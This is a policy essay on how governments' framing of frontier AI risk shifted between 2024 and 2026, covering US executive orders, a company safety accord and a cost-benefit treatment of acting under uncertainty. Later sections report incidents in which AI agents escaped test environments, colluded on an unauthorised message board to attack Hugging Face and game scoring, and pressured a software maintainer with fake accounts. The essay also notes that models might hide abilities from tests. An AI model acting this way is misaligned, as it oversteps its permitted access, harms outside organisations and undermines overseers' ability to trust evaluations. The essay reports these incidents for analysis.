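The EU changed its tone more than its law. In Paris, von der Leyen told leaders that three new generations of more powerful models had appeared in just over a year, and that some people expected AI to approach human reasoning within another year (von der Leyen (2025), in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). She then praised the summit for being "focused on action" and announced a plan to bring European AI investment to €200 billion. The Commission also withdrew a proposed liability directive that dealt mainly with ordinary harms and would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue.

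The EU kept the AI Act's rules on catastrophic risk. Since August 2025, developers of the largest general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to do this, and it includes chemical and biological weapons and loss of control among those risks. Less than two weeks later, the White House published an action plan that did not mention loss of control as a danger.

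South Korea followed a similar course. Parliament passed a general AI law in December 2024, during the crisis that followed President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law. Kraus quotes commentators who found it "far more innovation-friendly" than the EU's act, but it still includes safety duties for developers of very large models. According to the European Policy Centre, South Korea, Japan, Singapore, Canada and France all launched AI safety institutes after the Seoul summit. France, which did the most to shift public discussion away from catastrophic risk, thus began testing models at about the same time.

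Canada changed its prime minister but not its governing party in March 2025, when Mark Carney succeeded fellow Liberal Justin Trudeau. Carney's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in June that Canada had put too much weight on warnings and regulation. The same month, Carney hosted the G7 summit, where leaders issued a statement on AI for prosperity.

Kraus searched that statement for the word "safety" and did not find it. The leaders worried mainly about strain on power grids and being excluded from the technology. In its 2023 code of conduct, by contrast, the G7 had asked developers to test for biological threats and for models that might copy themselves. Kraus also found that the G7 wrote about AI mostly with enthusiasm from 2016 to 2018, which makes the 2023 warnings look more like an exception than the starting point.

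China fits the idea of a general retreat least well. It attended the Seoul summit in person but did not sign the ministers' statement. But in September 2024, a Chinese standards committee published an AI safety framework that included the possibility of AI systems competing with people for control, and a second version a year later gave loss of control more prominence. China also presented a new safety body around the time of the Paris summit. CSIS calls it China's answer to requests for a safety institute, though it works differently from the British and American ones. Chinese officials faced the same technological race as the Americans and had access to the same public evidence, yet wrote more about losing control. Their reasons may be partly domestic, because a ruling party that highly values stability has its own reason to fear systems nobody controls.

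In March 2024, India's government told companies to get permission before releasing certain AI models, then quickly backed down after industry complained. When it hosted the next summit in February 2026, it named it the AI Impact Summit. Macron told the audience that the real name was simpler, "AI together", according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron*. A name and a speech are weak evidence, but neither suggests a return to the priorities of the Bletchley summit.

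### How American influence weakens the comparison

The comparison shows that new governments alone did not change the framing. Macron's government resisted rules for powerful models in late 2023, and in 2024 it planned a summit that left loss of control off the agenda. Foreign elections can't explain those choices, but the government's interest in investment and a national AI company can. South Korea's broader agenda also came before both elections.

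Most of the other evidence dates from after Trump's return and is harder to use, because these governments were dealing with the new American one every week. Kraus, who considers the Trump administration the most important cause of the wider shift, describes several ways it pressured other governments. In February 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules or taxes hurt American companies. His officials lobbied against the EU's AI Act. Leaders who needed American support on trade or Ukraine had good reason to avoid an argument about AI.

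This problem is worst for the G7 statement, since the US could block any sentence it disliked. Carney prepared the statement while Trump was imposing tariffs on Canada and talking about annexing the country. The Commission's withdrawal of the liability directive may not be independent evidence either, although France had questioned that proposal before Trump's election.

The few cases from November 2024 or earlier support a narrower conclusion. Governments under economic pressure wanted to talk more about opportunity regardless of who led them, but most still named the gravest dangers, and at Seoul they did so more precisely than before. Of the governments studied here, only France was already preparing to omit loss of control. The dangers disappeared from joint texts in 2025, when France hosted the Paris summit and the United States had a veto in the G7.

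## Did new evidence change US policy in 2026 without a change of government?

Donald Trump was president throughout 2026, so a change of government cannot explain why his administration changed its approach to frontier AI that year. In 2025 he had cancelled Biden's executive order on AI, and his officials had published a plan for winning the AI race. In June 2026 he asked companies to let the government examine their most capable models before release, and in September he and six technology executives signed a safety accord. Rishi Sunak also changed course while in office in 2023, but Trump's case is a harder test of whether new evidence can change policy, because he had campaigned against federal oversight of AI.

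### A model too capable to release

In April, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview was too powerful to release to the general public. Forrest (2026), in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released*, calls this a first and a "wake-up call" for many people in government. The danger was hacking, where models still failed at the longer exercises in January 2025. Mythos Preview was the first model to beat a small, weakly defended test network belonging to Britain's AI Security Institute, as the institute later noted in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026).

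Anthropic had an interest in making its model sound impressive, but it was also giving up sales. Officials could also check its claims, because earlier agreements let NIST receive major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to the Congressional Research Service. OpenAI then released GPT-5.5-Cyber, which also proved good at hacking and added to the worry in Washington, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

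The effect on policy was quick. That spring the White House began considering "a formal government review process" for new models, and The Week's *AI* put Mythos first among three causes. Some officials compared the idea to the FDA's approval of new medicines. The White House floated a compulsory review and then backed away from it in May (E&E News' *Trump’s big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*). *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, repeats a remark that "No one cared about AI until Mythos". The remark is unfair to the people who had worked on AI policy for years, but the essay treats it as basically true of the administration.

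### Twelve days between the draft and the order

The White House sent companies a draft executive order on 19 May. The next day it invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign it on 21 May (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). Trump called off the ceremony that morning. "I didn’t like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

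David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser, had spoken to him the night before. According to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that a review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might one day become compulsory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg objected too. According to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, Sacks called the draft "just something doomers wanted". But the industry was split, and OpenAI reportedly supported the order (SiliconANGLE (2026)). Another reported reason, a more trivial one, was that the most important chief executives could not come to the ceremony.

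Trump signed a revised version on 2 June, this time in private. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits three officials with reviving it: Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff; Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary; and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told them that models would only become more powerful and that the White House therefore could not postpone an order forever.

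The two versions are nearly identical, so their differences show what the objectors won. In the May draft, companies could give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The signed order cut this to 30 days. Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The drafters also put the commerce secretary above the head of NIST in the list of officials to consult.

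The ban on compulsory licensing was already in the draft, although Defense One presented it as another change. The objectors therefore gained little beyond a shorter review. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks had won the battle over delay but "lost the war".

### What Trump asked for in June

In the signed text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave most of his instructions to the government. He gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening their defences against hackers and told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where officials and companies would find software flaws and distribute fixes. Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities were to get help with cyber security, including access to the most capable models where appropriate.

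The part of Trump's order about frontier models differs from Biden's approach in two ways. First, Biden used computing power to decide which companies had to report, whereas Trump told officials to develop a classified test of hacking ability and let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models met the threshold. Hacking ability is a better measure of danger than computing power, but outsiders cannot check the test. Second, Biden's reporting was compulsory, whereas developers could decline to take part under Trump's order. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major companies declined.

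Trump named only two dangers in the order, hacking and the theft of American technology. The order does not mention biological or chemical weapons, or contain the words "catastrophic" or "safety". The word "risk" occurs once, in a phrase about protecting companies' confidential information from insiders. Trump also kept the previous year's language, opening with a refusal to "stifle" innovation through burdensome regulation.

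This explains why observers disagreed about how much had changed. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) described a "fundamental shift" away from a hands-off approach. The Congressional Research Service saw the same voluntary methods as before and a continued move from safety to security. Cameron is right that the government's proposed actions were a fundamental shift, but its description of the danger continued the move from safety to security, as the Congressional Research Service observed.

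Trump did not say what should happen if the government found a model too dangerous. Mitchell (2026) had reported in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*, before the planned signing in May, that the draft would put off that question. It was also unclear whether agencies could do the work. Trump told them to hire more security specialists through Tech Force, a recruitment scheme that had brought in only ten people between December and late May.

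### The ban on Anthropic's models

On 12 June, ten days after he signed the order, the government went much further against one company, Anthropic. The Commerce Department used its export powers to stop foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's new Mythos 5 model. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic". The Congressional Research Service wrote that the government had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

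Trump's promise not to create a licensing system applied only to actions under one section of his June order. It did not limit the use of other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them. The AEI essay called the result an "ad hoc licensing regime", and Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* criticized "wild swings" in policy.

Officials partly restored access on 26 June. In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" on the risks but, as the Al Habtoor Research Centre pointed out, did not say what the risks were. A year earlier, he had promised that standards would no longer limit innovators. His department had now restricted a commercial AI model more severely than Biden ever did, without publishing the evidence that might have justified the restriction.

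### Agents break into real systems

Until the summer of 2026, nearly all the evidence that AI systems might act against their operators' wishes came from laboratory experiments. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

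Anthropic then reported four cases in which Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems. Its staff had told the models that they were in a simulation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company judged that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Meta also reported an incident of its own, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

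These incidents meet only part of the definition of loss of control. The agents acted against their developers' intentions, but they killed nobody, and the incidents did not show that people were unable to stop or correct them. Still, nobody had told the agents at Hugging Face to attack, whereas officials had planned in June for people who use AI agents to break into computers, and Trump had told prosecutors to concentrate on them.

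The administration's first response was secretive. On 4 August, officials met the leading companies to go through the voluntary review that Trump had ordered in June. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) linked the meeting to models that "seemingly went rogue". Fortune's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so only companies that might take part would know its details. Smaller developers were unhappy about this, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

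### The accord of 29 September

Trump signed two texts about AI on 29 September. The one with legal force, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and had nothing to do with danger. According to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026), the legal definition stayed the same, although Trump's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new one. Trump thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. People who worry about existential risk have long used "superintelligence" for a machine that far surpasses humans and might escape their control, but Trump meant the word as praise.

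The other text was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Under its terms, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have:

- internal controls that monitor the models' abilities and alignment;
- a separate internal team that checks whether those controls work;
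- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The accord names dangers well beyond those in the June order. Mascellino lists cyber, biological and chemical threats, and a requirement that models do not hack or enter systems "in unintended ways". The text Trump signed also uses the word "alignment" in the researchers' sense, whereas Marc Andreessen, later one of his donors, had treated the word in 2023 as a cover for censorship.

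Mascellino reports no language about catastrophe in the accord, and nothing about stopping work on a model that fails its checks, as OpenAI, Google and Meta had promised to do in Seoul. That same week, investors could read a blunter warning in Anthropic's leaked share prospectus, that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

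No law requires the companies to honor the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves, although the signatories accepted that laws might eventually make sense. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". While Trump was praising self-policing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

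### Human control and the talks with China

The June order also removed an obstacle to talks with China. According to WIRED, Bessent had wanted to explore a similar framework with Beijing but had to wait until the administration settled its own policy. After a summit in September, the US announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026).

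Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not say what these were. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Bessent described a narrower agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that neither government had put this in a written statement.

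The phrase about human control is weak evidence of a change in American thinking, because it comes from the Chinese side, and Chinese officials had been writing more about loss of control since 2024. The channel for incidents is stronger evidence, because a government sets one up when it believes that an AI system could do something its owners did not intend, which a rival might mistake for an attack. In Paris in February 2025, Vance had described the threat as hostile countries misusing AI, a view that would have given him little reason to want such a channel.

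### Burnham's speech

In Britain, new evidence coincided with a change of prime minister. Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer, but Labour remained in government. On 30 November, Burnham called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that a tipping point could be near at which AI improves itself without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, November 2026). He wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

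Ministers already believed in this danger, but they later gave it more prominence. Peter Kyle had warned of it in his Munich speech but not in that day's press release, whereas Burnham's office put human control in the headline.

British officials had also seen the problem themselves. In a July test by the AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, October 2026). Any prime minister would have found that hard to ignore. But Burnham also didn't need to defend Starmer's growth plan or the institute's new name, and with Trump now talking about guardrails, a British warning was less likely to cause trouble with Washington. The test, the change of prime minister and Trump's shift could all have contributed, and the timing doesn't show which did.

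Burnham changed less on legislation. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reported that he had indicated international principles should come before a British AI law. Labour had promised that law in 2024.

### Was it the evidence?

The official texts of 2026 suggest that evidence mattered, because the dangers governments named changed as new evidence appeared.

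| Text or talks | Evidence just before | What it asks for | Dangers named | Language of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber | Cyber defence; voluntary access for up to 30 days | Hacking and theft of technology | None |
| Company accord, 29 September | Agents break into outside systems | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Hacking, biological and chemical threats, misaligned models, unintended break-ins | None reported |
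| US–China talks, September to November | The same incidents | A dialogue, an incident channel and unspecified "guardrails" | Loss of human control, in China's account | None reported |
| Burnham's speech, 30 November | The same incidents, including one in a British test | An international compact | AI that improves itself without human direction | A warning of a tipping point |

Before the summer, the evidence showed what people could do with a capable model, and Trump wrote about hackers. After agents broke into systems without being told to, he signed a text about models that do this. New evidence explains this match between events and his texts better than a general change of mood in Washington would.

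The dispute with Anthropic is the most serious rival explanation for what happened in June. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" because it refused to let the armed forces use its models for "any lawful purpose" and wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported that the two sides were still in court when other companies were signing agreements with the Pentagon. Sacks had accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a regulatory strategy "based on fearmongering". On 30 April the administration blocked the expansion of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for sharing Mythos with selected organisations, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

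Hostility of this kind could explain why the Commerce Department acted so harshly against one company and gave so few reasons, but it cannot explain an order that applied to every developer and that Anthropic welcomed. Officials who thought Anthropic exaggerated its dangers should have been especially unlikely to believe its claims about Mythos. They acted anyway, which suggests they found the claims convincing.

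**Public opinion** is harder to separate from evidence. Americans were to vote in midterm elections on 3 November, and their support for AI development had been falling. *The New York Times*, as quoted by Demystify, reported that officials feared "political repercussions" if there was a devastating AI-enabled cyber-attack. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged Trump to sign the May draft, so he had reason to think some of his supporters wanted oversight. But officials could fear blame for an attack only if they thought one was likely enough to matter, and Mythos had made it more likely. The accord came five weeks before the vote, when Trump benefited from being seen to act on the break-ins. That political benefit may explain the ceremony better than it explains the accord's terms.

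**Industry pressure** determined how much the government asked for. A few phone calls stopped the draft order in May, and nothing new about the danger seems to have emerged in the twelve days before Trump signed the revised version. In that time, he gained the industry's agreement to a 30-day review. In September, companies helped to produce an accord that they would enforce themselves. Lobbying can therefore explain why both measures were voluntary, but not why an administration that had spent a year removing rules wanted a review at all. The executives who asked for an order could count as lobbying for one, but they cited the growing power of their models.

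Competition with China did not consistently push the administration in either direction. Trump cited America's lead as his reason for postponing the draft. Twelve days later he signed nearly the same text, which referred to "global AI dominance", and Bessent could then start exploring talks with Beijing. Officials could use the rivalry to argue for speed, better defences or an agreement, so we can infer little from it about which they would choose.

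Another reason for caution is that the president's advisers had changed. Sacks had shaped the policy of 2025, but by May 2026 he was arguing his case by telephone while Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross ran the negotiations in the White House. If Sacks had still been in his old post, the same evidence might have produced a later or weaker order. Changes of personnel therefore matter even without an election, and the events of 2026 do not show that new evidence changes policy by itself.

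### Why earlier evidence had not been enough

Officials in Washington had plenty of other evidence before April 2026, including expert warnings, written tests in biology and laboratory experiments on deception. The administration mentioned weapons in its 2025 plan, but it did not ask on those grounds to see models before release.

Even a real attack had not been enough to change US policy. A month after Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude for spying, Trump signed an order against state regulation of AI. People had directed the spying campaign, and the public account of it came almost entirely from Anthropic, which the administration distrusted. The later evidence came from more than one company. A second developer soon matched some of what Mythos could do, and several companies confirmed break-ins by their own models.

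The evidence that persuaded officials came from demonstrations on real computers, including ones like their own. A model that finds a flaw in a bank's software proves its ability within minutes, and engineers can then repair the flaw. When a model scores highly on a virology test, people still disagree about whether anyone could use the knowledge in a laboratory.

The June order did not cover biological weapons, although a pandemic could kill far more people than a cyber-attack. This may be because no incident had demonstrated the biological danger as Mythos had demonstrated the danger from hacking. The September accord did mention biological and chemical threats, although there had still been no such incident. The companies were already testing for these threats and had added safeguards against them in 2025, so the wording probably came from their existing practice. A government that waits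 for proof can still act in time on hacking, where small failures come before large ones, but the first convincing demonstration of an engineered virus could itself be the catastrophe.

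## Can a new framing be justified when the evidence has not changed?

A government can reasonably change its policy on AI without any new evidence about the danger. Evidence helps to show how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and whether a policy would prevent it, but it cannot settle how much growth, money or military advantage a country should give up for that protection. The choice between evidence and politics as the cause of a change is therefore partly a false one, because any decision about risk involves both.

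Officials and lobbyists often blur evidence with judgments about priorities. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence people submit when US agencies consider AI rules, borrows a distinction from research on science policy. "Issue advocates" offer evidence that narrows the options towards a policy they favour, while "honest brokers" offer evidence that widens them. An advocate's evidence may be accurate and still reflect an unstated judgment about priorities. For example, the claim that "the evidence does not justify regulation" depends partly on how costly the speaker thinks regulation would be.

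### A worked example

Suppose a government acts on a risk if the expected loss a policy would prevent exceeds the cost of acting. That expected loss is the probability of the harm, multiplied by the size of the loss and by the share of the risk the policy would remove. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates of the real danger.

Experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and the loss at $10,000 billion, roughly the value of a million lives at $10 million each. US agencies routinely use that value per life, according to the economist Charles Jones in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). A proposed safety rule would cut the risk by a tenth, so its benefit is 0.01 × $10,000 billion × 0.1, or $10 billion.

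The government in office thinks the rule would cost $5 billion, and adopts it. The opposition puts the cost at $50 billion because it also counts what companies slowed by the rule would lose to foreign rivals. The opposition wins the election and repeals the rule at once, although nobody has learned anything new about the danger.

| Probability of catastrophe | Benefit of the rule | Old government (cost $5 billion) | New government (cost $50 billion) |
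|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | $3 billion | Does not act | Does not act |
| 1% | $10 billion | Acts | Does not act |
| 2% | $20 billion | Acts | Does not act |
| 6% | $60 billion | Acts | Acts |

The old government acts whenever the probability is above 0.5%, and the new one only when it is above 5%, so new tests that doubled the probability to 2% would not change either government's decision. When the probability is between those figures, the two governments can agree on every fact about the danger and still disagree about the threshold for acting. A government with a high threshold might also take no action during years of worsening results and then act suddenly, without any change in its priorities, because one result pushed the probability past 5%.

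How far a country would fall behind by acting is also partly a question of evidence. It depends on how long a technological lead lasts and how much rules slow companies down, and researchers can study both. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and concludes that giving up safety rules gives a country an advantage that soon disappears.

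In the example, suppose lost ground accounts for $45 billion of the new government's $50 billion estimate of the rule's cost. If the $45 billion figure is ten times too high, the rule's true cost is $9.5 billion, and the new government should have kept the rule. But a narrow gap also means that a country could lose its lead entirely after a short delay. Abiri's further claim that well-designed rules can help innovation relies heavily on research into environmental regulation, which may not apply to AI.

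### What economists have calculated

Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to existential risk. Someone who values their life at $10 million would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than the US economy produces per person in a year. The right amount to spend is lower, because money can remove only some of the risk. In his main case, he assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade. He also assumes that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that a full year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year.

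He also varied the assumptions and found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified in most cases, even if people cared nothing for future generations. Spending nothing made sense mainly when the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model. It finds that society should give up at least 10% of its consumption each year even if the risk is about 1%, which it treats as the low end of expert opinion.

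Nobody has measured the most important inputs to these models, including how much safety a billion dollars would buy. The models also concern money, whereas the new government in the example worries mainly about falling behind. In earlier work, Jones found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also helped people live longer. But his results make it hard for a government to justify accepting a 1% chance of extinction while spending almost nothing to reduce it. It would have to argue that the risk is lower or that spending does not work, and it would need evidence for either claim.

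### Where this defence stops

A government can defend a change of priorities by arguing that the danger is real but costs too much to prevent. That argument doesn't justify denying the danger, because a high cost of prevention does not make a disaster less likely. The new government in the example raised the estimated cost and correctly left the probability unchanged.

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 shows what can happen when people confuse practical reasons with evidence. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) recounts how engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets fail. NASA officials did not want another delay, the contractor's managers overruled their engineers, and seven people died. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, while NASA's engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100. The managers had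 real reasons to care about the schedule, but those reasons had no bearing on whether the seals would hold.

Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. If the loss in the example were ten times larger, the new government's threshold would fall from 5% to 0.5%, so it should act on a 1% risk after all. A government that dismisses a potentially enormous harm therefore needs strong grounds for thinking it very unlikely, and a lack of proof that the harm will occur is not enough.

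One objection is that anyone could then block any technology by imagining a large enough disaster. Price concedes this for tiny probabilities, but replies that experts' estimates for AI are much higher. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. These estimates are opinions, and Price formerly helped run a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. But a minister who sets the estimates aside should be able to explain why they are wrong.

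A government also can't use its priorities to justify ignoring new findings. It may examine a result and decide that it changes nothing, as both governments did when the probability doubled. But it has to examine each result to know that, because the next one might take the risk past its threshold.

Ceasing to collect evidence is the hardest step to defend. Suppose the 1% in the example reflects uncertainty about the technology, with one chance in ten that the true probability is 10% and nine chances in ten that it is zero. A perfect test could reveal which. If the test showed 10%, the new government would gain $50 billion by adopting the rule, which would bring $100 billion in benefits at a cost of $50 billion. A one-in-ten chance of that gain makes the test worth $5 billion. The old government would have adopted the rule anyway, so it would value the test only for the nine-in-ten chance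 of saving $5 billion, which is worth $4.5 billion. The government that is more reluctant to regulate therefore has slightly more reason to pay for testing.

Real tests are far from perfect, but they are much cheaper than that. The £240 million Britain allocated to AISI in 2025 is a small fraction of either figure.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reach a similar conclusion about law in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They separate rules that limit what developers may do from rules about how developers work, such as duties to register models, document tests and report incidents. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is the first kind of rule and a required nutrition label is the second. They argue that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone the first kind of rule but is a reason to adopt the second kind sooner.

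"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 measures that would help governments learn more about AI. In February 2025, Britain and the United States each had only one fully in place, a government AI institute. The paper also warns that Trump's repeal of Executive Order 14110 might permanently stall a proposed rule on reporting models and computing power. By the paper's standard, Trump could defend refusing to license AI models more easily than ending the duty to report on them.

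Companies may fear that reporting will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that it will do so only if the information persuades policymakers. But officials can also misread information or use it to put pressure on a company whose chatbot they dislike. Limiting what officials may ask for would address these risks better than requiring no reporting.

### Did governments correct an exaggeration?

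Some people instead defend the new framing of 2025 as a correction, arguing that governments exaggerated the danger in 2023. If they are right, the framing could have changed even if governments' priorities had not.

Critics made this complaint before either change of government. Two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 civil society organisations told Rishi Sunak that the summit focused too much on speculative risks and too little on threats "in the here and now", according to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023). The computer scientist Deepak P (2024), in *AI Safety*, worried that officials would call a system safe as long as its harms stayed hidden. If an AI system rejects a job applicant for reasons linked to race without explaining why, the applicant may never find out. These critics wanted governments to do more about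 AI, so they would not have welcomed everything Trump did in 2025.

MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, makes the clearest case that the new framing corrected an earlier mistake. In his view, policymakers in 2023 were embarrassed by "science-fiction fears" but afraid to dismiss them, so they adopted the vague term "AI safety" to cover both those fears and real dangers. He hoped the Paris summit would push existential risk aside for good, and thought AISI's new name described its work better. But he counted biological and chemical weapons and cyber-attacks among the real dangers, and wanted public institutes to keep testing models for them. The Paris statement mentioned none of these, so it left out much more than his argument supports.

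In *Expert Comment*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green also welcomed the shift, partly because they think a policy that puts workers first requires governments to stop treating safety as the overarching aim of regulation. This argument is about priorities, so it would hold even if the danger were as large as people feared in 2023.

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, made a factual claim when he wrote in August 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as quoted in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). He pointed out that five American companies were competing closely, so no single system had taken over. He added that models still could not set their own objectives and needed people to check their work, but acknowledged that "this could change".

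His evidence counts against the fear that a single AI would pull far ahead of the others. It does little to address the fear of misuse, which competition may make more likely by putting powerful models in more hands. He also praised downloadable models for offering 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost, but users can remove safeguards most easily from these models. That same month, OpenAI released GPT-5 with extra protections against its use for biological weapons.

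Governments had not made such extreme claims in 2023 either. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, called loss of control an unlikely danger and "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now". He said some experts thought it would never happen. As in the worked example, he argued for acting anyway because the consequences would be so serious, and the measures he chose were fairly cheap. Critics can still say he gave extinction too much attention, because organising a world summit on a subject suggests that it is urgent, whatever caveats a prime minister adds.

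The strongest reply to the correction argument is that measured capabilities were rising by 2025. Writing on the first full International AI Safety Report ended on 5 December 2024, and when the report came out the next month, Bengio noted that AI had already become more capable. Even if the warnings of 2023 went beyond the evidence at the time, governments softened them just as the evidence for them was growing. A correction was much easier to justify for extinction and loss of control, where experts still agreed that existing models lacked the necessary abilities, than for weapons and hacking.

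### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to choose a policy while the evidence is still coming in, a problem Bengio called an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may prove unnecessary, but waiting may leave society exposed, especially if AI suddenly becomes much more capable.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives several reasons why evidence arrives slowly. Researchers often cannot explain why a model produces a particular output, and tests do not reliably predict how it will behave in real use. Companies keep much of what they know to themselves, and a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less careful others. The best models improve from month to month, but a major law usually takes years.

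Biden's computing threshold shows how early action can go wrong. It counted only the computing power used to train a model, but developers have since improved models by letting them compute for longer when they answer.

Waiting for more evidence has also gone badly. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and Casper and colleagues describe similar appeals by opponents of action on climate change. Their examples show that an industry can keep demanding more evidence long after the demand has stopped being reasonable. But the danger proved real in all of them, so they are no guide to how often such demands were sensible.

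A government cannot decide from evidence alone which mistake to risk. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who compares hospitals with courts. An emergency room treats many healthy people for suspected heart attacks because missing a real one could be fatal. A criminal court lets some guilty people go free because convicting an innocent person is worse. When Howard Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", he asked for something closer to the court's standard of proof, although a missed catastrophe is more like a missed heart attack.

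Governments can ease the dilemma by deciding in advance what they would do if certain evidence appeared. Many AI companies already make such "if-then commitments" in the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul. For instance, they commit to stronger security if a model could meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also took the evidence dilemma as a starting point for policy. California has since passed SB 53, which requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents, helping officials learn about risks before deciding on stricter limits.

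These commitments are only as reliable as the tests they depend on, and outsiders have rarely checked whether companies keep their promises. A model that detects a test might also hide a dangerous ability, in which case the company would not make the promised response.

A government that cares most about growth could still use this method. The new government in the worked example could announce that it would bring back the rule if the probability rose above 5%, and pay scientists to keep measuring that probability. Voters could then see its priorities and what evidence would lead it to change its policy.
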